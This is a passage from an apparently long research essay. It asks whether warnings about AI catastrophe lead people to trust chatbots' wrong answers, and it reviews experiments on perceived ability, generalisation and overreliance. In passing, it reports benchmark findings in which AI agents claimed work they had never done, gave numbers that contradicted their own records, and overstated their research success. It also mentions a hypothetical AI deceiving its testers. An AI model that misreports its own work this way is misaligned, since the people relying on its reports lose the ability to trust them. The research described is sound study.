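This is still weak evidence against the premise. The combined score mixes ability with preference, so a reader who came to expect better AI doctors but also to prefer human ones could have the same total as before. The items about doctors and teachers were inconclusive on their own. They also concern AI in a decade or two, not the chatbot that a person with a headache has on their phone today. And with 97 readers and no comparison group in this part of the study, Hou and colleagues could have missed a small effect.

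A much larger experiment suggests that expectations of AI are hard to change even when a message is entirely about AI's future abilities. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 Americans, most of whom read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers from software engineers to nurses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), participants' estimates of when automation would take their own and other people's jobs barely changed. Only the 2060 forecast made them significantly more worried about job loss, and the researchers suspect that people found it more believable than the earlier dates. The messages didn't mention catastrophe, and public expectations may since have risen or become easier to change. Still, a warning that only implies great ability may have no more effect than these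 direct forecasts did.

Slightly more research has examined trust in AI after a risk message, though only for ordinary risks. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people in Germany read a news article about a study in which a chatbot gave patients better answers than doctors did. Some versions stressed the benefits, and others stressed uncertainty, possible harm and questions of accountability. When the article described the chatbot neutrally, readers of the positive version trusted AI 0.43 points more on a seven-point scale than readers of the risk version. The gap almost disappeared when the article called the chatbot precise and objective, or warm and empathetic.

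In a second experiment, 868 people read either a positive or a risk-centred article about AI and labour shortages, then used a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject, brain–computer interfaces. The choice of article made no clear difference to their trust in the chatbot, except for a drop of about 0.05 points among readers of the risk-centred version, which the researchers attributed to fear.

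If anything, these results go against the claim that warnings about AI's power make people trust it too much, because risk articles produced less trust than positive ones or about the same. But both versions of the first article reported that a chatbot had outperformed doctors, so both may have raised readers' trust in AI. The experiment cannot rule this out because it had no group that read nothing about AI.

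The table lists the nearest thing to each relevant measure that the researchers report.

| Experiment | Perceived ability | Trust in AI | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | None | None | None |
| Existential Risk Observatory, both studies | None | None (trust in the news outlet only) | None |
| Johanna | None | None | None (plans to read and talk about AI risk only) |
| Hoes and Gilardi | What AI "will cause or be capable of causing"; "perceived power" | None | None |
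| Hou and colleagues | Whether AI will match doctors and teachers in 10–20 years | None | Preference for an AI doctor or teacher |
| Menon and Zhang | When AI will automate jobs | None | None |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Accuracy and quality of AI's information | Yes | Intention to use |

### Three reasons for fearing AI

The well-documented rise in fear cannot substitute for the missing measure of how capable people think AI is, because people can fear AI for at least three reasons, and only one of them involves a high opinion of its ability.

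One claim in risk messages is that AI is powerful. If someone comes to believe that AI will soon out-plan and out-hack everyone who tries to stop it, they have raised their estimate of its ability, at least for planning and hacking.

Another reason to fear AI is that it makes mistakes. Software could kill many people by misreading a radar signal or shutting down a hospital's power supply in error. A reader who fears AI for this reason has good reason to check what a chatbot tells them about blood-pressure tablets, and may well do so more than before.

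The remaining reason is distrust of whoever owns or controls AI. One specialist surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) named "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the most pressing current risk. Someone could hold that view whatever they think of AI's ability. It might make them suspicious of a chatbot's advice on which painkiller to buy, if they think the company earns money from the recommendation, but they might still accept its arithmetic.

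Specialists are divided in this way too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for the years to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the top risk, weapons and cyberattacks, while 23.5% chose concentration of power, which is largely a worry about who controls AI, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. Overreliance and unsafe use, a worry about people depending on systems that fail them, ranked eighth of 24.

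Fear of losing control to AI does not necessarily mean that people think it is capable. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports a study in which researchers told some participants about problems with handing government tasks to AI, such as officials becoming dependent on it or citizens being unable to assess or contest its decisions. On a seven-point scale, the feeling of losing control averaged about 5.4 in these groups, compared with 4.14 among people who read about human officials. These participants could have felt a loss of control without thinking the AI was capable, because an agency can also become dependent on mediocre software, and citizens can be unable to challenge its decisions.

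People can raise their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe without thinking AI is any more likely to become powerful. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that AI becomes able to overpower humanity, and a 25% chance that people lose control of it if it does. Their estimate of catastrophe is 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. If their estimate is 15% after a talk, they may now think AI is more likely to become that able (0.60 × 0.25), or they may only be more pessimistic about control (0.40 × 0.375). Their answer on the questionnaire would be the same in both cases. The Harvard event dealt with control as well as power. Kestin asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because developers train them on human writing. The rise of six percentage points there could therefore have come from either change.

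The Doomsday packet gave readers several reasons to fear AI. One was that AI might seize power by hacking into systems, which suggests great skill. Another was that Microsoft's chatbot Tay started posting offensive tweets within a day of its release in 2016, which suggests the opposite. Hou and colleagues found that readers lost confidence in safety testing, the detected change most relevant to this question, while the combined score for replacing human workers did not change. This fits readers becoming more pessimistic about control without changing their opinion of AI's ability. That interpretation is tentative because answers to the questions directly about humans losing control were inconclusive.

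## Why skill at hard tasks is taken for reliability at others

Most people would trust someone who has proved a famous theorem to split a restaurant bill. This is sensible, because people who are skilled at a hard task are usually also skilled at easier tasks of the same kind. The second premise of the four-premise argument is that people reason the same way about AI. If so, someone who comes to believe that AI can break into computer networks or solve open problems in mathematics would also expect it to answer questions about ibuprofen correctly.

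Expecting an AI that is skilled at hard tasks to be reliable at others would do little harm if AI's abilities were correlated the way people's are. The expectation matters only if people judge AI's reliability at one task by its skill at another, and its abilities are uneven enough to make those judgments wrong.

### How people choose what to ask

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, describe this kind of inference mathematically. A person sees how a language model answers one question and revises their belief about how it would answer another. They call the rule for this revision the *human generalization function*.

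These beliefs matter because people choose what to ask. A developer can test every model on the same fixed set of questions, but in daily use the questions depend partly on what the user thinks the model can do. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance on the questions people choose as

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x))$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is a question and $f(x)$ is the model's answer. $t(x, f(x))$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. $h(x \mid f)$ is the fraction of the person's questions to this model that are $x$, which can differ from model to model. The sum over all questions is the proportion of answers that are correct. A fixed test replaces $h(x \mid f)$ with a fraction $p(x)$ that is the same for every model.

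A model can therefore do at least as well as another on every fixed test and still do worse when people use it. The researchers give the example of two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The basic model can do nothing else, while the advanced model can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

Suppose a user has 30 questions of each kind. After a short trial, the user concludes correctly that the basic model can do only arithmetic, and wrongly that the advanced model can do all mathematics.

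| | Basic model, fixed test | Advanced model, fixed test | Basic model, questions the user asks | Advanced model, questions the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 30 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right |
| Single-variable calculus | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Not asked | 0 of 30 |
| Multivariable calculus | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | Not asked | 30 of 30 |
| Share right | 33% | 67% | 100% | 67% |

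In the formula, each of the 30 arithmetic questions makes up 1/30 of what the user asks the basic model. The model answers all of them correctly, so its performance is 30 × 1/30, or 1. Each of the 90 questions the user asks the advanced model makes up 1/90 of the total, and the model answers 60 correctly, so its performance is 60 × 1/90, or 0.67. The basic model could not outscore the advanced one on any fixed test, because the advanced model correctly answers every question that the basic one does.

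The advanced model's user still gets 30 more right answers, along with 30 wrong ones. A student who can check answers at the back of the book might accept that trade, but it would be a bad one for drug doses.

People also don't decide what to ask AI based only on what they expect it to do well. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), 54% of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", and more than 21% used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday, although almost no one had said they would use it for either task. Convenience or habit probably explains this better than a high opinion of AI. The person with the headache may ask the chatbot about ibuprofen regardless of what they read that morning. If so, a warning would affect what they ask less than what they do with the answer.

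### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard AI benchmarks, on topics including mathematics, literature, law and business. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

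Most pairs of questions picked at random left people's estimates unchanged. The researchers therefore used BERT, a small language model they trained on earlier responses, to favour pairs that seemed likely to change them. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for a method based only on whether the answer people saw was correct.

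According to BERT's predictions, people generalise between subjects that seem related. If a model gets a chemistry question wrong, they are likely to revise their estimate of how well it will answer a question about metabolism, but a correct answer about a television sitcom does not change their estimate for arithmetic. Wrong answers are also more likely than right ones to change someone's estimate, with average predicted chances of 0.46 and 0.32 respectively.

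Some of these inferences were badly mistaken. Llama-2, one of the models tested, worked out an economic quantity but failed at basic arithmetic. It tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then got an almost identical puzzle wrong. It also correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality rested on, but failed to identify which of two short stories described a clearly immoral act, even though in one the narrator stabs someone in the heart. In each case, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the second question right.

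The researchers then compared how well people's expectations would fit each of eight models. For each question, the score is $b$ if the model is right and $\alpha(1-b)$ if it is wrong, where $b$ is the person's belief that the model will be right and $\alpha$ is the extra weight on the model's mistakes. They averaged these scores and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. The weight corresponds to how confident someone must be before using a model, which is $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. With a weight of 1, they use it whenever they think it more likely than not to be right, while a weight of 99 means they must be 99% sure.

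At the 50% level, GPT-4, the strongest model in the comparison, had the best score (0.569) and Alpaca, one of the smallest, had the worst (0.466). At the 99% level, the order was reversed, with Alpaca scoring best (0.392) and GPT-4 worst (0.379). Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence and may do worse than smaller ones when mistakes have serious consequences.

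That reversal is weak evidence. The two scores at the 99% level are only 0.013 apart, and GPT-4 was still ahead at the 90% level. With so much weight on mistakes, the score mostly reflects how doubtful people are about the questions a model gets wrong. Both scores imply that people would give the model a somewhat over 60% chance of answering such questions correctly. Also, BERT generated the beliefs used in this comparison, which covered 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the beliefs are not what people said about GPT-4 itself.

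All eight models are long out of date, and no one appears to have published the same comparison for models from 2025 or 2026. The survey is better evidence that people generalise between subjects that seem related, and that this sometimes misleads them.

### When human difficulty is a good guide

People seem to judge what AI will find hard by what humans find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this "human projection". They had people predict ChatGPT's performance on mathematics problems chosen so that their difficulty for humans was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved them. People still relied heavily on human difficulty. The mistake could persist even after people had seen many of the results, leading some to use AI too much and others too little. Making the AI seem less like a person reduced the overuse.

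*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports an experiment in which people expected an AI agent's different abilities to be closely linked, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

Later research suggests that how hard people find a problem is sometimes a good guide to how hard models will find it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models the same everyday reasoning problems. People got 71% right on average, and the best of the openly available models did about as well. Models mostly struggled with the same kinds of problem as people. For the model that resembled people most, the correlation across categories was 0.89. In *SciPredict* (2026), models tried to predict the results of scientific experiments and did better on the questions that human experts had rated as easier.

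So judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for humans works in some areas and fails in others, and users have no obvious way of telling which kind of area they are in. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that tasks difficult for humans can be easy for models, and that models may struggle with mundane ones. A further problem is that the ratings in *SciPredict* came from experts. A pharmacist may know whether a question about taking ibuprofen with a particular blood-pressure tablet is routine, but the person with the headache probably does not.

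Asking the model how hard a question is may not help much. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models took a graduate economics exam and rated the difficulty of each problem. They could identify the hardest problems, but for the rest, their ratings were barely related to whether they succeeded. Adding a red herring to the problems hurt their performance most on the ones they had rated as easy. In *SciPredict*, too, the experts' ratings predicted the models' accuracy better than the models' own ratings did.

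*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people's expectations of an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. In the study, 240 people used a simulated assistant for checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The assistant's answers came from a script, so the researchers could set its accuracy separately for each task. If a person's estimate of its accuracy was 10 percentage points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was typically 3 to 4 points higher.

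This is the most direct support for the second premise because it concerns what people believe about a single system across different everyday tasks. But some of the link may come from general attitudes, since people more inclined to trust automation also started with higher estimates.

The researchers expected a rational user to judge the system afresh on each task, which seems too strict. Someone who knows little about a new system can reasonably treat its skill at checking grammar as slight evidence that it can plan travel well. The mistake would be to give that evidence too much weight, or to keep relying on it after the system has done badly at the new task.

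As participants saw results, they revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, would require. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a mathematical model of people working with AI, also assumes that repeated use does not fully correct such misjudgements, because it is hard to learn what a system can do. Outside an experiment, people may never find out whether an answer was right. For example, someone who takes the wrong dose of ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice and feels fine has no sign that the advice was wrong.

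### How uneven AI is in late 2026

AI's most impressive recent results are in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by one of its models, with progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two relied on.

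Someone who hears about these results could easily misjudge how reliable a chatbot is, because readers of the release saw only the attempts that OpenAI chose to publish, whereas a chatbot user sees every answer. Only three of the 722 papers (0.4%) were withdrawn, and any mathematician might make a sign error. But TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the release covered only 372 of them, or roughly 9%. That low share is no criticism of the model, since the problems were unsolved.

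The conditions also differed from those of an ordinary chat. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the results came from an internal model that the company was still working to release. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro, an expensive version of the chatbot. OpenAI also supplied versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, whereas no such check exists for a quick answer about a headache.

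AI does worse on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. Kapoor and Narayanan were early critics of the 2023 pause letter but now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

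*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers and asked the papers' human authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

Larger tests have found the same weakness as these two case studies. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a benchmark in which nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers to existing research, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Scientists at US national laboratories proposed the research directions and listed the conditions a good paper had to meet. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, usually because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers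 that contradicted its own records.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

These results show a wide gap between verifiable and open-ended work. They come from only a few months of 2026, so they don't by themselves show that the gap is growing.

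The results also don't show that chatbots often get everyday questions wrong. Whether ibuprofen is safe with a common blood-pressure tablet is a short question with an established answer that many medical texts discuss. An AI system could fail at original research, like writing a paper on plasma physics, and still answer almost every question of this kind correctly. The results matter more as a warning about appearances. The agents' papers looked like real research even when the work behind them did not exist, so someone who judged them by how expert they sounded would have missed the problem.

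Sources that look sound can mislead in the same way. An article in the AI Incident Database describes a study that tested ChatGPT with questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. The study used GPT-4o, an old model, so the figures don't indicate today's error rates. But it shows how an answer can cite a real paper and still mislead readers who don't open the source and see that it has been retracted.

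### Feats that people only hear about

Findings from the experiments on generalisation may not apply to warnings about AI. In most of those experiments, people saw how a system had performed. Someone who reads a warning usually sees no answers, but learns from a journalist or campaigner that some AI system, often not the one they use, has done something remarkable.

Vafa and colleagues' results give the objection some support. If a chatbot's correct answer about a sitcom doesn't raise people's expectations of its arithmetic, a report about its work on an unsolved geometry problem may not raise their expectations of its advice on painkillers. Regular users may also give more weight to their own experience, such as seeing a chatbot get their local pharmacy's opening hours wrong, than to news of a theorem.

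But reports could also mislead people more than direct experience does, because they mostly describe successes. People who try a chatbot themselves will notice at least some of its mistakes, which tend to change their expectations more than successes do. Someone who hears only that AI has solved hundreds of open problems doesn't see those mistakes.

The word "AI" may add to the confusion. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that using one label for systems that fold proteins, play chess and translate text suggests that a single technology can do all three. This argument was stronger when each of those tasks needed its own program. Many people now use one chatbot for many tasks, so they can reasonably think of it as a general tool. But the label can still lead them to credit the chatbot on their phone with the results of a model that its maker has not released.

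Descriptions of AI can change what people believe about it even when they see none of its answers. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a short video that presented language models as companions credited them with more developed thought and emotion than other participants did. But these are beliefs about AI's mind, and someone could think a chatbot has feelings without trusting it on drug doses.

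People's opinions of one AI system also spread to others, but the known examples involve bad impressions. Biswas and colleagues describe research by Richardson and others in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. They also cite a study by Manoli and others in which people who saw one AI behave harmfully became more distrustful of AI systems in general. If warnings work the same way, a story about an AI that deceived its testers might lower people's expectations of their own chatbot.

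The closest evidence on catastrophic-risk messages is still Hoes and Gilardi's ambiguous finding that headlines about extinction mainly changed ratings of catastrophe. Researchers could run a cleaner test by telling one group about OpenAI's 372 problems and another about both the problems and the 4,000 attempts. They would then ask both groups, and a comparison group, how often a chatbot would be right about drug interactions.

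Until someone runs such a test, Biswas and colleagues' result suggests a rough upper limit. People's own experience with an assistant carried over at a rate of 30% to 40%, and a report about a different system would probably not carry over more strongly. The invented calculation in the discussion of the four premises used 50%. If the rate were 30% to 40% and the other figures stayed the same, a message that raised people's estimate of AI's ability by 10 points would lead them to accept 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points more of a chatbot's wrong answers, rather than 2.

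## Whether people who think AI intelligent take more of its advice

The third premise is that people who expect AI to be more capable accept more of its answers, including wrong ones. In the invented calculation, people accepted 0.4 percentage points more wrong answers for each extra point of estimated ability. One study measured a similar relationship and found a value fairly close to 0.4.

### Advice on country populations

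In the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 Americans 40 questions each about country populations, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%).

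Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of each of 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten concerned feelings, such as happiness, fear and guilt. The average rating was 59 for intelligence and 12 for feelings.

The advice conflicted with a participant's first answer on about 15 of the 40 questions, and participants switched to it 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT more intelligent switched more. In a regression, each extra point of rated intelligence went with about 0.31 percentage points more switching, so a difference of one standard deviation (25 points) would go with about 8 percentage points more.

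People who credited ChatGPT with feelings switched less. The coefficient was −1.04, but the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval −2.04 to −0.04). Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may expect an emotional machine to be volatile or biased.

All this switching barely improved accuracy, which ended at 63.1%, not significantly higher than before the advice. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, exactly one of them was right. Both were about equally accurate, so the advice was right in roughly half of these cases. The averages imply that a typical participant switched nine times, correcting about 4.6 mistakes and abandoning about 4.4 right answers. They also imply that when participants disagreed with the advice, they switched to it about 60% of the time if it was right and about 57% of the time if it was wrong.

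People who could barely tell good advice from bad would probably adopt more wrong answers the more often they switched. This makes the result relevant to overreliance, although the published analysis relates intelligence ratings to all switches, not specifically to switches towards wrong answers.

If we replace 0.4 with 0.31 and assume that 30% to 40% of a change in belief carries over to everyday tasks, a message that raised estimates of AI's ability by 10 points would lead people to accept 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points more wrong answers. This calculation treats a rating of general intelligence as an estimate of ability at the task. It also treats the whole correlation as cause and effect, which may be wrong.

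### How many wrong answers people accept anyway

Whether one percentage point matters depends partly on how many wrong answers people accept without a warning. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) measured this with seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In their first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation.

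On puzzles where the chatbot would give a wrong answer, people consulted it 52.8% of the time and, when they did, followed it 79.8% of the time. They therefore accepted the wrong answer on about 42% of these puzzles. When the chatbot gave them a right answer, they followed it 92.7% of the time. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people followed 73.2% of the wrong answers they got from the chatbot. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

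The name may be too strong, because people who rely too much on AI sometimes still think critically about its answers. The percentages also overstate the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people already tend to give, and people working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, so many of those who gave the chatbot's wrong answer would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone were right 45.8% of the time, compared with 31.5% for people using the chatbot when it was wrong and 71.0% when it was right. People with access to the chatbot were nevertheless more confident in their answers, at 77% against 65%.

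The figure is lower but still substantial when people converse with an AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed hard questions on physics, probability and logic with an AI assistant, one question at a time. When participants weren't told the correct answers, an assistant that had argued only for wrong answers still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for an assistant with a perfect record.

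An extra percentage point would add little to rates like these, and it would be very hard to detect. If each person judged a single wrong answer, an experiment would need about 29,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 75% to 76%. A study with a few hundred participants could easily miss a rise that small.

The baseline rate at which people reject a chatbot's wrong answers can vary a good deal. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a small lottery and told them after every puzzle whether they had been correct. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback.

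### Trust and overreliance

Researchers have asked people in several studies how much they trust AI, which depends partly on how capable they think it is. Among people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, those who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. People with higher trust scores were also more likely to consult the chatbot. People who trust AI more may therefore be more exposed to wrong answers about ibuprofen, because they ask more often and accept more of the answers.

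In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment included both the doctors who accepted more misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 60 laypeople who answered school science questions. Across the groups, the correlation between trust and switching to the assistant's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, and the correlation between trust and overreliance ranged from 0.50 to 0.78.

Those correlations look far stronger than anything in the population quiz, where reported trust in ChatGPT's advice on the task correlated with switching at 0.58. Much of the difference may come from the method. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped all the decisions by trust score, from 0 to 10, and correlated the averages for each score. Averaging removes most of the variation between individuals, so the averages can correlate strongly even when a trust score poorly predicts what any one person will do.

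The correlation of 0.425 between trust and following advice in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is also questionable. The same analysis reports negative correlations, from −0.17 to −0.35, within each explanation condition, and it is hard to see how both results can be right. The participants' comments are easier to interpret. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", and such checking is how lower trust would be expected to protect people.

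In the population quiz, participants who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, but they did not change their answers to follow it more often than others did. A message that makes AI seem conscious rather than intelligent might therefore change how much people say they trust it without changing how often they follow its advice.

### Ability is not the only thing people want

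In *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, that compared preferences for AI and for humans. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations for tasks at which it seemed more capable than humans and which seemed to need no personal treatment. When either condition was not met, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. Trivia questions about populations suit AI because hardly anyone wants personal treatment when answering them.

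MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales. But they are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even though it has proved at least as good as people at it, because they want a diagnosis to take account of them personally.

This supports the third premise only in part. People tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable, but on some tasks they may prefer a human however capable they think AI is. Whether ibuprofen is safe with one's own tablets is a personal question, so a reader newly impressed by AI might still prefer to ask a pharmacist. But the studies in the meta-analysis compared AI with a human rather than with no advice at all, so they don't show what that reader would do if the pharmacy were closed.

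The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about individuals. Coders rated how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment each task called for, so the results show that people favour AI more on some tasks than on others, but not whether people with a higher opinion of AI favour it more than other people do. The preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. Preferring AI's advice on a task where it is better than people would be good judgement.

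### People who know less about AI

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) asked four groups whether enthusiasm for AI rises with knowledge of it, and between 64% and 74% of each group guessed that it does. All 36 senior executives at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

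The guess was mostly wrong. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions and measured in several ways how willing they were to use it. Students with lower scores were more willing to let a chatbot help write their assignments. In a sample representative of the US population, people with lower scores more strongly preferred AI to a human for tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. People in countries with less AI expertise also viewed AI products more favourably.

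In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were slightly more willing to use it, but not because they thought it was more capable. They rated it less capable at tasks such as driving a car or writing a news article, and were more afraid of what it might do to humanity. Their willingness was 0.04 points higher on a seven-point scale for each of 17 questions they got wrong. According to the researchers' analysis, they were more willing because they found AI more magical and felt more awe at it.

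This matters for risk advocacy because awe could make people receptive to AI without making them think it is more capable. Someone who hears that AI is "basically out of science fiction", as Jacob Coxon put it, might feel both awe and fear. If the awe made them keener to use a chatbot, an experiment that measured only perceived ability would miss the effect. No one appears to have tested whether warnings about catastrophe have this effect.

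The finding is consistent with the third premise. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for AI's perceived ability and people's fear of it, the link between low knowledge and willingness to use AI strengthened. That would happen only if, among people with equal knowledge, those who thought AI more capable were more willing to use it, or those who feared it more were less willing, or both.

The pattern reversed for tasks that seem to need no distinctly human quality such as humour or emotion. People who knew more about AI were more willing to use it for these tasks. Checking a list of drug interactions is arguably such a task. None of these studies measured whether people accept AI's mistakes, which is different from being willing to use it. A student who knows little about AI might use it for every essay but check each one carefully.

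### What else could produce the link

The people in these studies had formed their opinions of AI before taking part. The simplest alternative to the third premise is that good experiences with chatbots lead people both to rate AI more highly and to follow its advice more readily, while the rating itself has no effect on whether they follow it.

An invented example shows how misleading this could be. Of 200 people, 100 have had good experiences with a chatbot and 100 have had bad ones. The first group follows 70% of its conflicting advice and the second follows 40%, regardless of how intelligent they say it is.

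| | Rate the chatbot highly | Rate it low | Conflicting advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good experiences | 80 people | 20 people | 70% |
| Bad experiences | 20 people | 80 people | 40% |
| Average advice followed | 64% | 46% | |

People who rate the chatbot highly follow its advice 18 percentage points more often than people who rate it low. But if a newspaper article persuaded everyone to rate it highly, nobody would follow its advice more often, because their experiences would not have changed.

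Experience with an assistant does affect both how much people trust it and how often they follow its advice. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed chatbots to behave with more or less competence while people discussed subjects such as biology and relationships with them. Reported trust was 2.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for the most competent version than for the least. When Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer after each conversation, people then followed assistants with a good record 67% of the time and assistants with a bad one 21% of the time. Reliance started high and fell when people saw mistakes, rather than building up as they saw correct answers.

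Taking advice can also raise people's opinion of the adviser. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports two studies in which people planned events such as a camping trip or an office retreat. In the first, people with more confidence in AI were more likely to ask for its advice, as the third premise would predict. In the second, the researchers randomly chose which of 300 participants would see the advice, and those who saw it ended up more confident in both AI and themselves. Their confidence rose even though the researchers had deleted an important step from every AI-written plan. People who chose to use the advice wrote more detailed plans but often failed to notice the missing step.

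Some of these explanations fit the population quiz poorly. About half of its participants rated ChatGPT's intelligence before they saw any advice, and their ratings were similar to those of people who rated it afterwards (58 and 60). People who happened to receive more accurate advice didn't rate it more intelligent either. So the advice in the quiz probably did not produce the ratings, though experiences from before the study could have. How often people used chatbots was not clearly related to how often they switched, but frequency of use is a poor measure of whether those uses went well.

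Alternatively, people may follow AI advice for reasons that have little to do with what they think of AI. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice became less willing to admit ignorance, even though the questions were chosen so that the advice was almost always wrong. The paper leaves open whether this happened because people trusted the AI, because having an answer to hand made it easier to commit to one, or because fluent text reduced the doubt that would otherwise have made them pause. A warning about AI's power could influence this behaviour only if trust was the cause.

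The true effect could also be larger than the correlation of 0.31 suggests. Tully and colleagues found that people who know more about AI tend to think it more capable but are less receptive to it on many tasks, perhaps because they know how it fails. If they also follow less of its advice, their caution would partly cancel the influence of their high opinion and make the correlation too low. A warning could then do more harm than the correlation implies, since it might raise readers' estimate of AI's ability without teaching them about its mistakes. To find out whether the estimate itself matters, researchers have to vary it at random, for example by giving randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same system.

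## Experiments that change only the description of the AI

Researchers use *framing* to mean describing the same system differently to different people. For example, two people might ask the same chatbot about ibuprofen after one reads that the chatbot is its maker's best model and the other reads that it is an old, weak one. If researchers assign the descriptions at random, past experience with chatbots is unlikely to explain a difference between the groups. None of the descriptions in these experiments mentioned catastrophe, so the experiments test the third premise separately from the others.

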